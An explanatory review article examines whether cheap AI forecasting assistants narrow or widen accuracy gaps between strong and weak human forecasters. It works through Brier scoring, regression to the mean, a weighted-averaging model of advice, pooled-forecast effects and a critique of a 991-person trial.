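# Whether cheap AI forecasting assistance narrows or widens gaps in judgment quality

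## What AI forecasting aids are and how a gap in judgment is measured

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to put a probability on a future event when a statistical model alone is not enough. Typical examples are whether a government will fall before the end of the year or whether a regulator will approve a drug by June. Intelligence analysts, investors and health officials regularly make such estimates, though they rarely write down a number. People often forecast badly. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals in 1988 to forecast political events up to five years ahead, they frequently struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance.

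People can now get a cheap second opinion on such questions from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A forecasting aid is an AI system that a person consults before giving their own forecast. How such aids affect the differences between people is less obvious than whether they help on average. Levelling happens when weaker forecasters gain more than stronger ones, so the gap in accuracy shrinks. Amplification happens when stronger forecasters gain more and the gap grows. Either is plausible, because a poor forecaster has more errors for the aid to correct, while a good one may be quicker to notice when the aid is wrong.

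### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly compare forecasters using the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 0.8 for an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A person's Brier score is the mean over all their questions, and lower is better.

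The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters can't expect to do better by shading their honest view. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, as in an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), and Alice says 0.6 while Bob says 1. Both would bet on "yes" and be right 60 percent of the time, so counting correct calls cannot separate them, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

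Older papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Halving an older score on a yes/no question makes it comparable with newer ones.

Forecasting is a good test of judgment because nobody can look up the answer beforehand and the outcome later shows who was right. It doesn't test judgments that have no outcome to check against, such as which questions deserve attention or what people should do about the answers.

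Luck makes small gaps in forecasting skill hard to measure. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. Three times in ten the event does not happen, and the worse forecaster gets the better score. The difference between their Brier scores averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

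### Forecasting skill and how long it lasts

Because luck plays such a large part in political forecasting, some scholars doubted that lasting skill in it existed. Evidence that it does came from a tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began in 2011. Five university groups competed, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of the project's volunteers through 199 questions over two years. The volunteers' scores were far more consistent from question to question than luck would allow. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and is near 0 for pure chance, was 0.88. The gap in accuracy between the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, chosen after the first 25 questions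 had closed, lasted for the rest of the tournament. These volunteers all had degrees, and on one reasoning test they did about as well as MIT students, so differences in the general public are probably larger.

Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in such tournaments. At the end of each season, after more than 100 questions, the Good Judgment Project gave that status to the top 2 percent of forecasters, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein's *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023). About 70 percent of them kept it from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This consistency doesn't reflect individual ability alone, because the project put superforecasters into elite teams, and teamwork was associated with accuracy (a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.22 for intelligence).

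Help for ordinary forecasters also predates AI. In each of its four years, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Trained volunteers had Brier scores 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones. In the first year the benefit varied with cognitive ability, which the researchers attributed to a limit on how accurate the ablest trained people could get. This pattern did not reappear in the next three years. Practice may also have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners. Among Mellers and colleagues' volunteers, the correlation between scores on a reasoning test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. More recently, in *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict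 how much different training modules would help.

### The forms an aid can take

The most familiar form is a chat assistant. The person asks questions, argues with the replies and then settles on a probability, so the help they get depends a good deal on what they think to ask. *AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which some participants had an assistant built to give superforecasting advice, while a comparison group had a less powerful model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

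An AI forecaster produces forecasts on its own, for people who simply want a number. It is usually a language model with added search and averaging. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, sort the designs into language models working from a prompt alone, models that search for evidence and use tools, and hybrids that join a language model to a statistical one. They are cautious about how much the language model contributes, and cite a test in which removing it from several numerical forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. For questions about events, the usual procedure resembles a human researcher's. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) searches for articles, uses what it learns to search again, and then assigns a probability. The current accuracy of these systems is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported parity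 with superforecasters in July 2026, but Dominus (2026) contests that reading in *The Copier Line*, and professionals still beat the bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

The third form is a research summary, which gives people evidence and arguments and leaves them to estimate the probability. In practice, the summary often comes with a numerical forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 cited sources. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts on American democracy, published three AI forecasters' written rationales beside experts' estimates in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*.

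These differences affect the gap. Anyone can copy a number, and two people who copy the same number end up equally accurate. But a reader who can tell which ten of 212 sources matter gets more from them than a reader who can't.

### Absolute difference, ratio and rank

Suppose a stronger forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 and a weaker one 0.20, and that both then use an aid.

| | Without the aid | With the aid | The gap |
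|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger forecaster | 0.10 | 0.06 | |
| Weaker forecaster | 0.20 | 0.14 | |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.08 | narrows |
| Ratio, weaker to stronger | 2.0 | 2.3 | widens |
| Rank of the weaker forecaster | second | second | stays the same |

The weaker forecaster improved by 0.06 points and the stronger one by 0.04, which narrows the gap. But the stronger forecaster's score, where lower is better, fell by 40 percent and the weaker one's by only 30 percent, which looks like a widening gap. Both descriptions are correct. Absolute points are the natural default here because they better show how much accuracy each person gained. Rank matters when the best forecaster gets the prize or the job, but it can hide how small the differences are, since someone comes last even when all the forecasters have almost the same score.

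The choice of measure affects how large a gap appears in published results. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model then on its benchmark scored 0.101. It describes the model's score as 0.02 points, or 25 percent, worse. It also reports that the model achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement on always answering 50 percent, compared with 68 percent for superforecasters. The difference between those two percentages is the 0.02-point gap divided by 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent.

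Many papers report gaps in standard deviations, and the size of such a gap depends on which standard deviation is used. Mellers and colleagues' best and worst groups differed by 0.54 of the standard deviation of people's scores on a single question, which is mostly noise. On the same scale, the volunteers' long-run averages had a standard deviation of 0.29. Measured against that, the gap is nearly two standard deviations.

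Standardising is still useful because questions differ in difficulty, and people who choose their own can look skilled by picking easy ones. Researchers therefore often subtract the average score on each question and divide by the spread of scores. To measure an aid's effect, though, they must take that average and spread from people without the aid. If an aid halves every difference among its users, their spread also halves, so dividing by it makes the gap look unchanged.

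An average score also doesn't show when a forecaster reached the right answer, so Schuler, Murmann and colleagues have proposed a time-weighted Brier score. If forecasters answer each question only once, an aid that leads slower forecasters to the right answer a month sooner might barely change their scores.

### Why the bottom group improves without any help

An experiment will show levelling even with a useless aid if the researchers split people into strong and weak groups based on a short forecasting test, give everyone the aid and then compare how much each group improves.

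The reason is regression to the mean. The people at the bottom of a noisy test include some who are poor forecasters and some who had bad luck, and the luck does not repeat. If a test has repeatability *r* (the correlation between the same people's scores on two sittings), a group that scored *x* when the average was *m* should score about *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) next time. Suppose the average is 0.20 and the repeatability is 0.5. Even without help, a bottom group that scored 0.28 should score about 0.24 next time and a top group that scored 0.12 should score about 0.16, which halves the gap between them.

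If an aid also improves everyone's score by exactly 0.03, the bottom group goes from 0.28 to 0.21 and the top group from 0.12 to 0.13. The aid appears to have helped the bottom group and slightly harmed the top group, although it helped both equally.

A control group reveals the error. If the aid is assigned at random, the people without it show how much each group would have changed anyway, as the Institute for Work & Health explains. In the example, the controls end at 0.24 and 0.16, and subtracting gives 0.03 for both groups. Statistical corrections made afterward are less reliable. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025), which covers biological studies of change, shows that one popular correction produces both false positives and false negatives. It recommends leaving the data uncorrected and finding out how repeatable the measure is, because without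 knowing that, any claim that a treatment works better at some starting levels than others is unfounded.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models a class in which nobody cheats. About 69 percent of students in the model score within ten points of their midterm on the final, so nearly a third move by ten points or more without any assistance. The model also includes a ceiling, since a student who scored 98 on the midterm has almost no room to improve. Forecasting has a similar limit. On events with a true probability of 0.6, nobody can expect a Brier score below 0.24, so an aid may help strong forecasters less because they have little left to gain.

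Mellers and colleagues kept luck in the selection from inflating the gap by choosing their best and worst groups on the first 25 questions and comparing them only on the later ones. Short tests for sorting forecasters have improved. The one-hour test in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, though a third of known superforecasters still scored below its 75th percentile. According to Telling the Future's commentary, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones.

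Another way to avoid the noise is to group people by a trait that is stable from day to day. The experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) splits participants by education. This measures a different gap, however, because education only loosely predicts who forecasts well.

### Aided answers and a person's own ability

Even a well-run experiment measures the gap between people's answers while they have the aid. The gap in their ability without it is a separate quantity, and the two can move in opposite directions. If everyone copies a good AI forecaster, the gap in answers falls to zero, but nobody has learned anything. Bastani and colleagues saw similar copying in AI models. When they supplied prediction-market prices with the questions, GPT-4.5 scored highest of the models on those questions, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the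 prices, so its score mostly reflected the market's accuracy.

For a single decision, the quality of the aided answer may be all that counts. A person's own ability matters when the aid is unavailable or wrong, and when they have to judge whether to believe it. Measuring that ability requires testing people without the aid. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help averaged 3.42 correct items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not, and their results with the AI overstated what they could then do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of that shortfall may reflect existing differences between those who did and those who didn't.

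## A simple model of when shared advice narrows the gap and when it widens it

A person who gets a second opinion usually ends up somewhere between their own estimate and the advice. A weighted average describes this in one line:

final forecast = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

The weight on advice, *w*, is 0 for someone who ignores the AI, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards its answer and 1 for someone who adopts that answer. Deference means a weight at or near 1.

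Suppose every question has a true probability, and each estimate differs from it by an error that averages zero over many questions. The variance of the error is its average square, so a forecaster with an error variance of 0.09 is typically off by 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Uncertainty in the world adds the same amount to everyone's expected Brier score on the same questions, so the difference between two people's expected scores equals the difference between their error variances.

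If the person's error and the AI's error are independent, the expected squared error of the final forecast is

(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × AI variance

There is no third term because the product of two independent errors averages to zero.

Suppose a weak forecaster has an error variance of 0.09, a strong one 0.01 and an AI system 0.0225. The AI typically misses by 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the strong forecaster and 30 for the weak one.

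| Expected squared error | Weak forecaster | Strong forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the AI | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.0800 |
| Both give it a weight of 0.5 | 0.0281 | 0.0081 | 0.0200 |
| Both weigh it optimally | 0.0180 | 0.0069 | 0.0111 |
| Both defer to it | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| The weak one ignores it, the strong one weighs it optimally | 0.0900 | 0.0069 | 0.0831 |

### When the gap narrows

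When both people give the AI the same weight *w*, its error adds the same amount to each person's total error, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The gap with the AI is (1 − *w*)² times the gap without it. Any weight above 0 narrows the gap, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it to a quarter.

For a given weight, the remaining gap does not depend on the AI's accuracy, so a narrower gap is not evidence that an aid is good. An AI system with an error variance of 0.2, far worse than either person, would also narrow the gap to 0.02 at a weight of 0.5. But the strong forecaster's error would rise from 0.01 to 0.0525, while the weak forecaster's would fall only from 0.09 to 0.0725.

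With the more accurate AI in the table, the weak forecaster gains at any weight, and the strong one gains only at weights below about 0.62. A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found weights close to that limit, 0.65 for one AI adviser and 0.55 for another. In the example, a weight of 0.55 would slightly help the strong forecaster, and 0.65 would slightly harm them.

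If both forecasters defer to the AI, the gap disappears. The weak forecaster's error falls to a quarter of what it was, while the strong forecaster's more than doubles because the AI is less accurate than they are. If AI forecasts are now statistically indistinguishable from those of the best people, the AI's variance in the example should be 0.01, and the strong forecaster would lose nothing by deferring. They would still do better by averaging their forecast with the AI's, which would halve their error.

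The best approach is to weight each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, use this rule as the benchmark for how people forecasting company earnings should combine private information with the current consensus. In the example, the weak forecaster should give the AI a weight of 0.8 and the strong one about 0.31. Each then does better than either they or the AI would alone, and the gap between the two forecasters is 0.011. Optimal weighting narrows the absolute gap whatever the three variances are, as long as the AI is equally accurate for both people.

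People need to know how accurate they are to weigh advice well, and weak performers often don't. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI system's estimate for half of the 160 photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone. With its help, the estimated spread in accuracy between the 25th and 75th percentiles shrank by 34 percent. People who misjudged their own accuracy gained less, and low performers were more likely to misjudge it. When the researchers simulated a group in which everyone knew their own accuracy, the spread shrank by 61 percent. Of those who saw the AI's estimates, 68 percent did worse than if they had copied them. The task was not forecasting, though, and the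 researchers had told participants that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best, which few people consulting a chatbot about an election would know.

Shared advice also narrows the gap when a person's errors resemble the AI's. Their errors are probably not independent, because both may have read the same misleading news story. If the errors are perfectly correlated and both people use a weight of 0.5, the gap is 0.035 instead of 0.02, which is still less than half the unaided gap of 0.08. Correlated errors are a greater risk for the strong forecaster, who at that weight does worse than they would alone once the correlation exceeds 0.25.

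*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different formula, which adds a fixed amount of AI output to each worker's own. This leaves the absolute gap between workers unchanged and shrinks it only relative to their average output. In the averaging model, both the absolute and the relative gap shrink, because the advice replaces part of each person's own error as well as adding its own.

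### How the gap can widen

These results all assume that the two people get equally good answers, and the simplest ones also assume that they give those answers equal weight. The gap can grow if either assumption fails.

If the weak forecaster ignores the AI while the strong one weighs it optimally, the gap rises from 0.080 to 0.083. The increase is small because the strong forecaster had only 0.01 of error to remove. If the weak forecaster moves just 2 percent of the way towards the AI, they gain more than the strong forecaster does and the gap narrows instead. The increase looks larger as a ratio, with the weak forecaster's error going from 9 times the strong one's to 13 times.

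A weak forecaster can end up in the same position without distrusting the AI. If they ask a leading question and the reply repeats their own estimate, their final forecast will be that estimate, however much weight they give the reply.

Chen and Meng's result depends on a novice and an expert getting equally good drafts from the same AI system, so that the expert does better only by editing. This is doubtful for forecasting questions, because one person may give the AI the exact wording, the deadline and the latest news, while another types a vague question, gets an answer to something slightly different, and believes it. AI-use skill, the ability to question an AI system well, judge its answers and combine them with one's own knowledge, probably varies a good deal between people.

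Suppose the weak forecaster has heard that the AI is reliable and gives its answer a weight of 0.8, which would be optimal for a typical answer. If their vague question produces an answer that misses by 40 points, their error rises to 0.106, worse than they would have managed alone. The gap between them and a strong forecaster who asked well is then 0.099. At that weight, though, an independent answer hurts the weak forecaster only if it typically misses by more than about 37 points. One as inaccurate as their own estimate would still cut their error by about a third.

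People can also give the advice more weight on questions where the AI's answer looks sound. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of how people use AI advice that separates taking too little of it from failing to tell good advice from bad. The averaging model shows roughly how much the ability to tell them apart matters. Suppose the AI's error variance is 0.005 on half the questions and 0.04 on the other half, which averages 0.0225 as before. The gap is 0.012 if only the strong forecaster can tell which half a question belongs to, and 0.011 if neither forecaster can. The strong forecaster's skill makes the advice narrow the gap slightly less, but it does not come close to widening it, because the weak forecaster, who starts 30 points off, gains much more from ordinary advice than the strong forecaster gains from using it selectively.

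Access matters more. If only the strong forecaster has the AI, the gap is again 0.083. If the weak one has it too but the strong one pays for a much better system, with an error variance of 0.0025, the gap is 0.016. That is a fifth of the unaided gap, although the ratio between their errors is 9, the same as without AI. Unequal access also creates gaps between people of equal ability. If one weak forecaster uses the AI optimally and another doesn't have it, their errors are 0.018 and 0.09. The difference of 0.072 is almost as large as the original gap between weak and strong.

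### Prediction and judgment

In the example, both people answer the same questions. In most jobs, people also choose which questions to ask and decide how to act on the answers, and they may differ more in those skills than in accuracy.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models prediction and judgment separately. A decision-maker picks an action whose payoff depends on something uncertain about the world. Prediction supplies information about the uncertain part. Judgment, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each case. In the paper's example, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction. A better fraud detector gives the bank a more accurate probability of fraud, but the bank still has to work out how costly it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In radiology, a system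 might put the chance that a liver mass is malignant at one in three, and someone still has to decide whether that justifies a biopsy.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb apply this to inequality in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025). AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled workers when they differ mainly in prediction, because it supplies what the unskilled lack. It widens the gap when they differ mainly in judgment, because people with good judgment get more out of each prediction. The economists place call-centre work in the first group, since the best agents there are mostly better at predicting which reply will help the customer.

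By this reasoning, levelling should be strongest when everyone answers the same fixed list of forecasting questions, which is almost pure prediction, and weaker when analysts must also notice which questions need asking.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgment and lowers the return to others. Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), divides judgment into two types. In its model, a worker looks for a way to improve a task, puts effort into it, and repeats this until they fail to find another. Opportunity judgment is the ability to find the next improvement, and payoff judgment is the ability to turn a successful improvement into something of value. A better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable, but it makes payoff judgment more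 valuable only if people do not cut their own effort so far that the work gets worse.

In forecasting, opportunity judgment would include finding the next question worth asking. Suppose two people are equally accurate on any given question, and each starts with one question. After each answer, the first has a 50 percent chance of thinking of another good question and the second has an 80 percent chance. On average, the first asks two questions and the second asks five. If the aid adds the same value to every answer, the second person gains two and a half times as much on average. A tournament that gives everyone the same questions would not measure this difference.

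In this model, when workers differ in both task skill and opportunity judgment, inequality first falls and then rises as the tool improves. Early on, the tool mostly makes up for missing skill, but later the number of opportunities a person can find matters more. Inequality falls at first only if differences in skill are large relative to differences in opportunity judgment. If everyone is equally skilled, it rises from the start. The shape also depends on the specific functions the economists chose to make the algebra tractable.

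The economists know of little research that measures these abilities separately. The exception they cite is a study of a university debate competition in which randomly chosen participants got an AI tool. The tool helped weaker debaters argue more clearly and helped stronger ones with credibility and refuting opponents. The economists interpret clarity as implementation skill, and credibility and refutation as judgment, but the study itself did not draw that distinction.

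### What shared advice does to the pooled forecast

Organisations often rely on a pooled forecast, the mean or median of many people's forecasts. An aid can make every individual's forecast more accurate while making the pooled forecast less accurate.

Suppose 100 weak forecasters make independent estimates, each with an error variance of 0.09. Their errors mostly cancel, so the mean has an error variance of 0.09 ÷ 100 = 0.0009, a typical miss of 3 points. Now suppose they all give the same AI forecast a weight of 0.5. Each person's error variance falls from 0.09 to 0.028. The people's own errors now contribute a quarter of 0.0009, or about 0.0002, to the error variance of the mean. But the AI's error is the same in all 100 forecasts, so averaging cannot remove it, and it contributes 0.25 × 0.0225 = 0.0056. The error variance of the mean is now about 0.0059, more than six times what it was,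 and the typical miss is nearly 8 points.

Da and Huang use an identity to explain the loss. The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Without the AI, the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.0900 − 0.0891 = 0.0009. With the AI, it is 0.0281 − 0.0223 = 0.0058. It rose because diversity fell by 0.067, while the individuals' average squared error fell by only 0.062.

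Da and Huang found the same pattern on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. The shared signal there was other users' earlier forecasts rather than an AI's estimate. Users who looked at these before forecasting were individually more accurate and relied less on their own information. But across 2,127 earnings announcements, the mean forecast of users who had not looked was more accurate 59 percent of the time. Users chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Da and Huang therefore worked with the website to hide other people's forecasts from randomly selected users, who could revise their own forecasts after seeing the others. In a pilot covering 13 stocks, the mean of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 10 stocks and the mean of the revised forecasts for 2, with one tie. Estimize then switched to blind forecasting for everyone.

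An organisation could collect the 100 forecasts before anyone consults the AI, then add the AI's forecast as one more opinion, with a small weight (about 0.04) based on its precision. The pooled error would be just under 0.0009, compared with 0.0059 when each person consults the AI privately. *Beyond AI advice* also favours combining independent human and AI judgments over giving people the AI's advice, though its model covers yes/no decisions rather than probabilities.

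Using different AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. If half of the 100 people switched to a second system that was equally accurate and had independent errors, the pooled error would be about 0.0030. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the pooled error would be 0.0053, only slightly better than with one system. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, which limits the gain from adding more of them. Grok 4 was unusually valuable in combinations because its forecasts were less like the others'.

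In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions and called them a single oracle with noise. This overstates the models' similarity. Spiro measured errors against what happened, scored as 0 or 1, so the luck in each outcome counts as an error that all the models share. On an event with a true probability of 0.5, two forecasters with the AI's error variance of 0.0225 and independent errors would show a correlation of 0.92 by this measure.

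The pooled result can reverse if people already share an error, perhaps because they all rely on the same newspapers. Averaging their estimates doesn't remove a shared error, just as it doesn't remove the AI's, but advice from an AI without that error reduces it. At a weight of 0.5, the aid improves the pooled forecast once the variance of the shared error exceeds about 0.0066. For people whose total error variance is 0.09, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 between any two people's errors.

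Real crowds may well exceed it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) mainly studies AI models that infer what their teammates want or know, but it also analyses three sets of human judgments. People were also wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, though the pattern was milder than in the models. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people in a crowd, although the luck in outcomes could inflate these too. Some shared error also arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. A person who typically misses by 30 points cannot be right on average about an event with a true probability of 0.05, because there is almost no room to miss on the low side. Weak forecasters will therefore tend to miss in the same direction on events that are nearly certain to happen or not to happen.

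If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the pooled forecast of 100 weak forecasters has an error of about 0.019, and giving the AI a weight of 0.5 lowers this to about 0.010. The benefit disappears if the correlation between the AI's error and the crowd's common error is above roughly 0.84. These errors could be quite similar, since language models learn from text that people wrote. Spiro compared which topics the models and the Metaculus community tended to overestimate. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but there were only five topics. For later questions, the correlation was slightly negative.

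The effect of shared errors also depends on how an organisation uses the forecasts. Beaumaster and Schrater work through a case with two beliefs, each wrong 20 percent of the time. These could be the beliefs of two analysts watching for an attack. If one correct warning is enough for the organisation to act, it is unprepared for 4 percent of attacks when the analysts' errors are independent and 20 percent when they always err together. If it acts only when both analysts warn, it is unprepared for 36 percent of attacks with independent errors and 20 percent with shared ones.

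## Experiments in which people forecast with an AI assistant

Under the averaging model, the gap between strong and weak forecasters should shrink if everyone gets equally good advice and gives it similar weight. Testing this requires an experiment in which some people forecast with an AI assistant, others forecast without it, and the researchers know beforehand who the stronger forecasters are. Few such experiments exist. The largest found that an assistant helped stronger and weaker forecasters equally, but it was too small to detect a narrowing even if the assistant had completely closed the measured gap.

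### A trial with 991 people

Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park, Ezra Karger, Sean Trott and Philip Tetlock ran the trial in November 2023 and reported it in *AI-augmented predictions*. They recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant forecast six numbers more than five weeks before anyone could know the answers. These were an index of US transport shares, the ruble's exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December, the number of commercial flights operating on 31 December, the number of AI papers posted to a preprint site that month, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Participants earned $5, and three drawn from the most accurate won another $100.

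The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chat assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The researchers instructed the superforecasting assistant to start from how often similar events had happened, adjust for the particular case and give a range. They instructed the noisy assistant to neglect such base rates and be overconfident. The control group got a much weaker model with instructions to be helpful but give no forecasts. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023 and it could not search the web, so it had no information about the seven months before the experiment.

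Everyone had to send the assistant at least one message and could then use it as much as they liked. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the assistant, leaving 991. A participant's error on a question was the distance between the forecast and the true number. To put flights and exchange rates on one scale, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also trimmed extreme values.

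The mean error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy one, reductions of 24 and 28 percent. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

The noisy assistant's success is odd because, when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the superforecasting one came closer to the truth on all six questions. Its estimate of migrant arrivals was 20 percent too high, while the noisy one's was 471 percent too high. The researchers suggest that part of the benefit came from discussing a question with a capable model that was willing to talk in numbers, whatever numbers it gave. As Xu and colleagues point out, the design can't isolate the cause. It also doesn't show how the people with GPT-4-Turbo would have compared with people who had no AI, because the control group had a chatbot too. The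 researchers acknowledge this but think the assistants are unlikely to have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been without AI.

### Why the skill comparison is weak evidence

Before the main questions, participants gave probabilities for three yes/no events and guessed the average answer that other participants would give. The researchers ranked everyone on both tasks and classed the top half as higher-skilled. Before collecting the data, they had filed a plan predicting that the assistants would help the lower half more. The table shows each half's mean error, calculated from the researchers' regression.

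| | Lower-skill half | Higher-skill half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Noisy assistant | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The two halves gained almost the same amount. The estimated differences in gain were 0.004 for the superforecasting assistant and 0.001 for the noisy one (p = .951 and .985, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than 95% of the time). Schoenegger and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps the less skilled.

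That reading is too strong, because there was hardly any gap for an assistant to narrow. The higher-skill half of the control group had an error only 0.06 lower than the other half, and this difference could be chance (p = .232). An assistant that closed the gap completely would have produced a difference in gains of 0.06, which is no bigger than the standard error of the estimate. A trial this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17, nearly three times the gap. Detecting complete closure with the same probability would have taken roughly eight times as many people.

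The confidence interval is wide enough that, if the lower half gained 0.21 from the superforecasting assistant, the higher half could have gained anything from about 0.09 to 0.32. The assistant could therefore have helped stronger forecasters less than half as much as weaker ones, or about 50% more.

The skill test adds uncertainty. Its three questions were whether, before the end of the year, US petrol would rise above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world, and Mike Johnson would lose his post as Speaker of the House. Earthquakes that strong happen more than a thousand times a year, and the other two events were very unlikely. The best scores went to people who recognised this and gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, which is a different skill from estimating how many aircraft are in the air. The researchers say their measure is noisy and can't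 identify consistently excellent forecasters.

A noisy skill test makes differences in gains look smaller than they are. If scores on the short test had a correlation of 0.3 with real skill, splitting people by those scores would show only about 30 percent of the true difference in gains between the stronger and weaker halves. Correcting for this would widen the uncertainty from plus or minus 0.12 to plus or minus 0.4, which is larger than the whole effect of either assistant. The trial does avoid bias from regression to the mean, because luck on the skill test affected all three randomly assigned groups alike.

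Results from GPT-4-Turbo are also a poor guide to the effects of current assistants. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes AI as already better than people at forecasting geopolitical events. People may give more weight to an assistant with a good record, which would narrow the gap further in the averaging model.

### The Bitcoin question and the pooled forecast

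One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network (its hash rate), distorted the results. The hash rate was in the hundreds of millions in the units the question used, and many participants may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, which was then in the tens of thousands of dollars. The control group's mean error on this question was 1.99, more than twice its error on any other, and made up 37 percent of the group's total error.

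On one question, the median forecast from people with the noisy assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than the medians in the other groups, so it happened to be closer to the correct answer. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this question, which they had not planned to do.

| | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
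| Mean error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant cut errors by 41 percent and the noisy one by 29 percent, a statistically significant difference. The comparison by skill still showed no clear difference.

The researchers used the medians to test whether assistants make the pooled forecast less accurate. Across all six questions, the noisy assistant improved the median and the superforecasting one made no clear difference. Without the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant nearly doubled the median's error, from 0.15 to 0.28, even though it made the average person more accurate. This is what the pooled-forecast calculation predicts when everyone consults the same bad adviser. The superforecasting assistant, which gave better advice,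 did not make the median less accurate.

However, the paper's description of the method leaves it unclear what these figures measure. According to the paper, the researchers took the median of each outcome variable, and their main outcome variable was a person's error. If so, the table shows the typical participant's error, not the error of the group's median forecast. The typical participant would then have done worse with the noisy assistant, while the average improved.

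That is possible because a few people made enormous errors. On the flights question, the control group's errors had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 1, which happens when most people are fairly close and a few are far off. The mean error was 0.15 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.03 with the noisy one. An assistant can prevent such errors just by telling people how large a number to expect.

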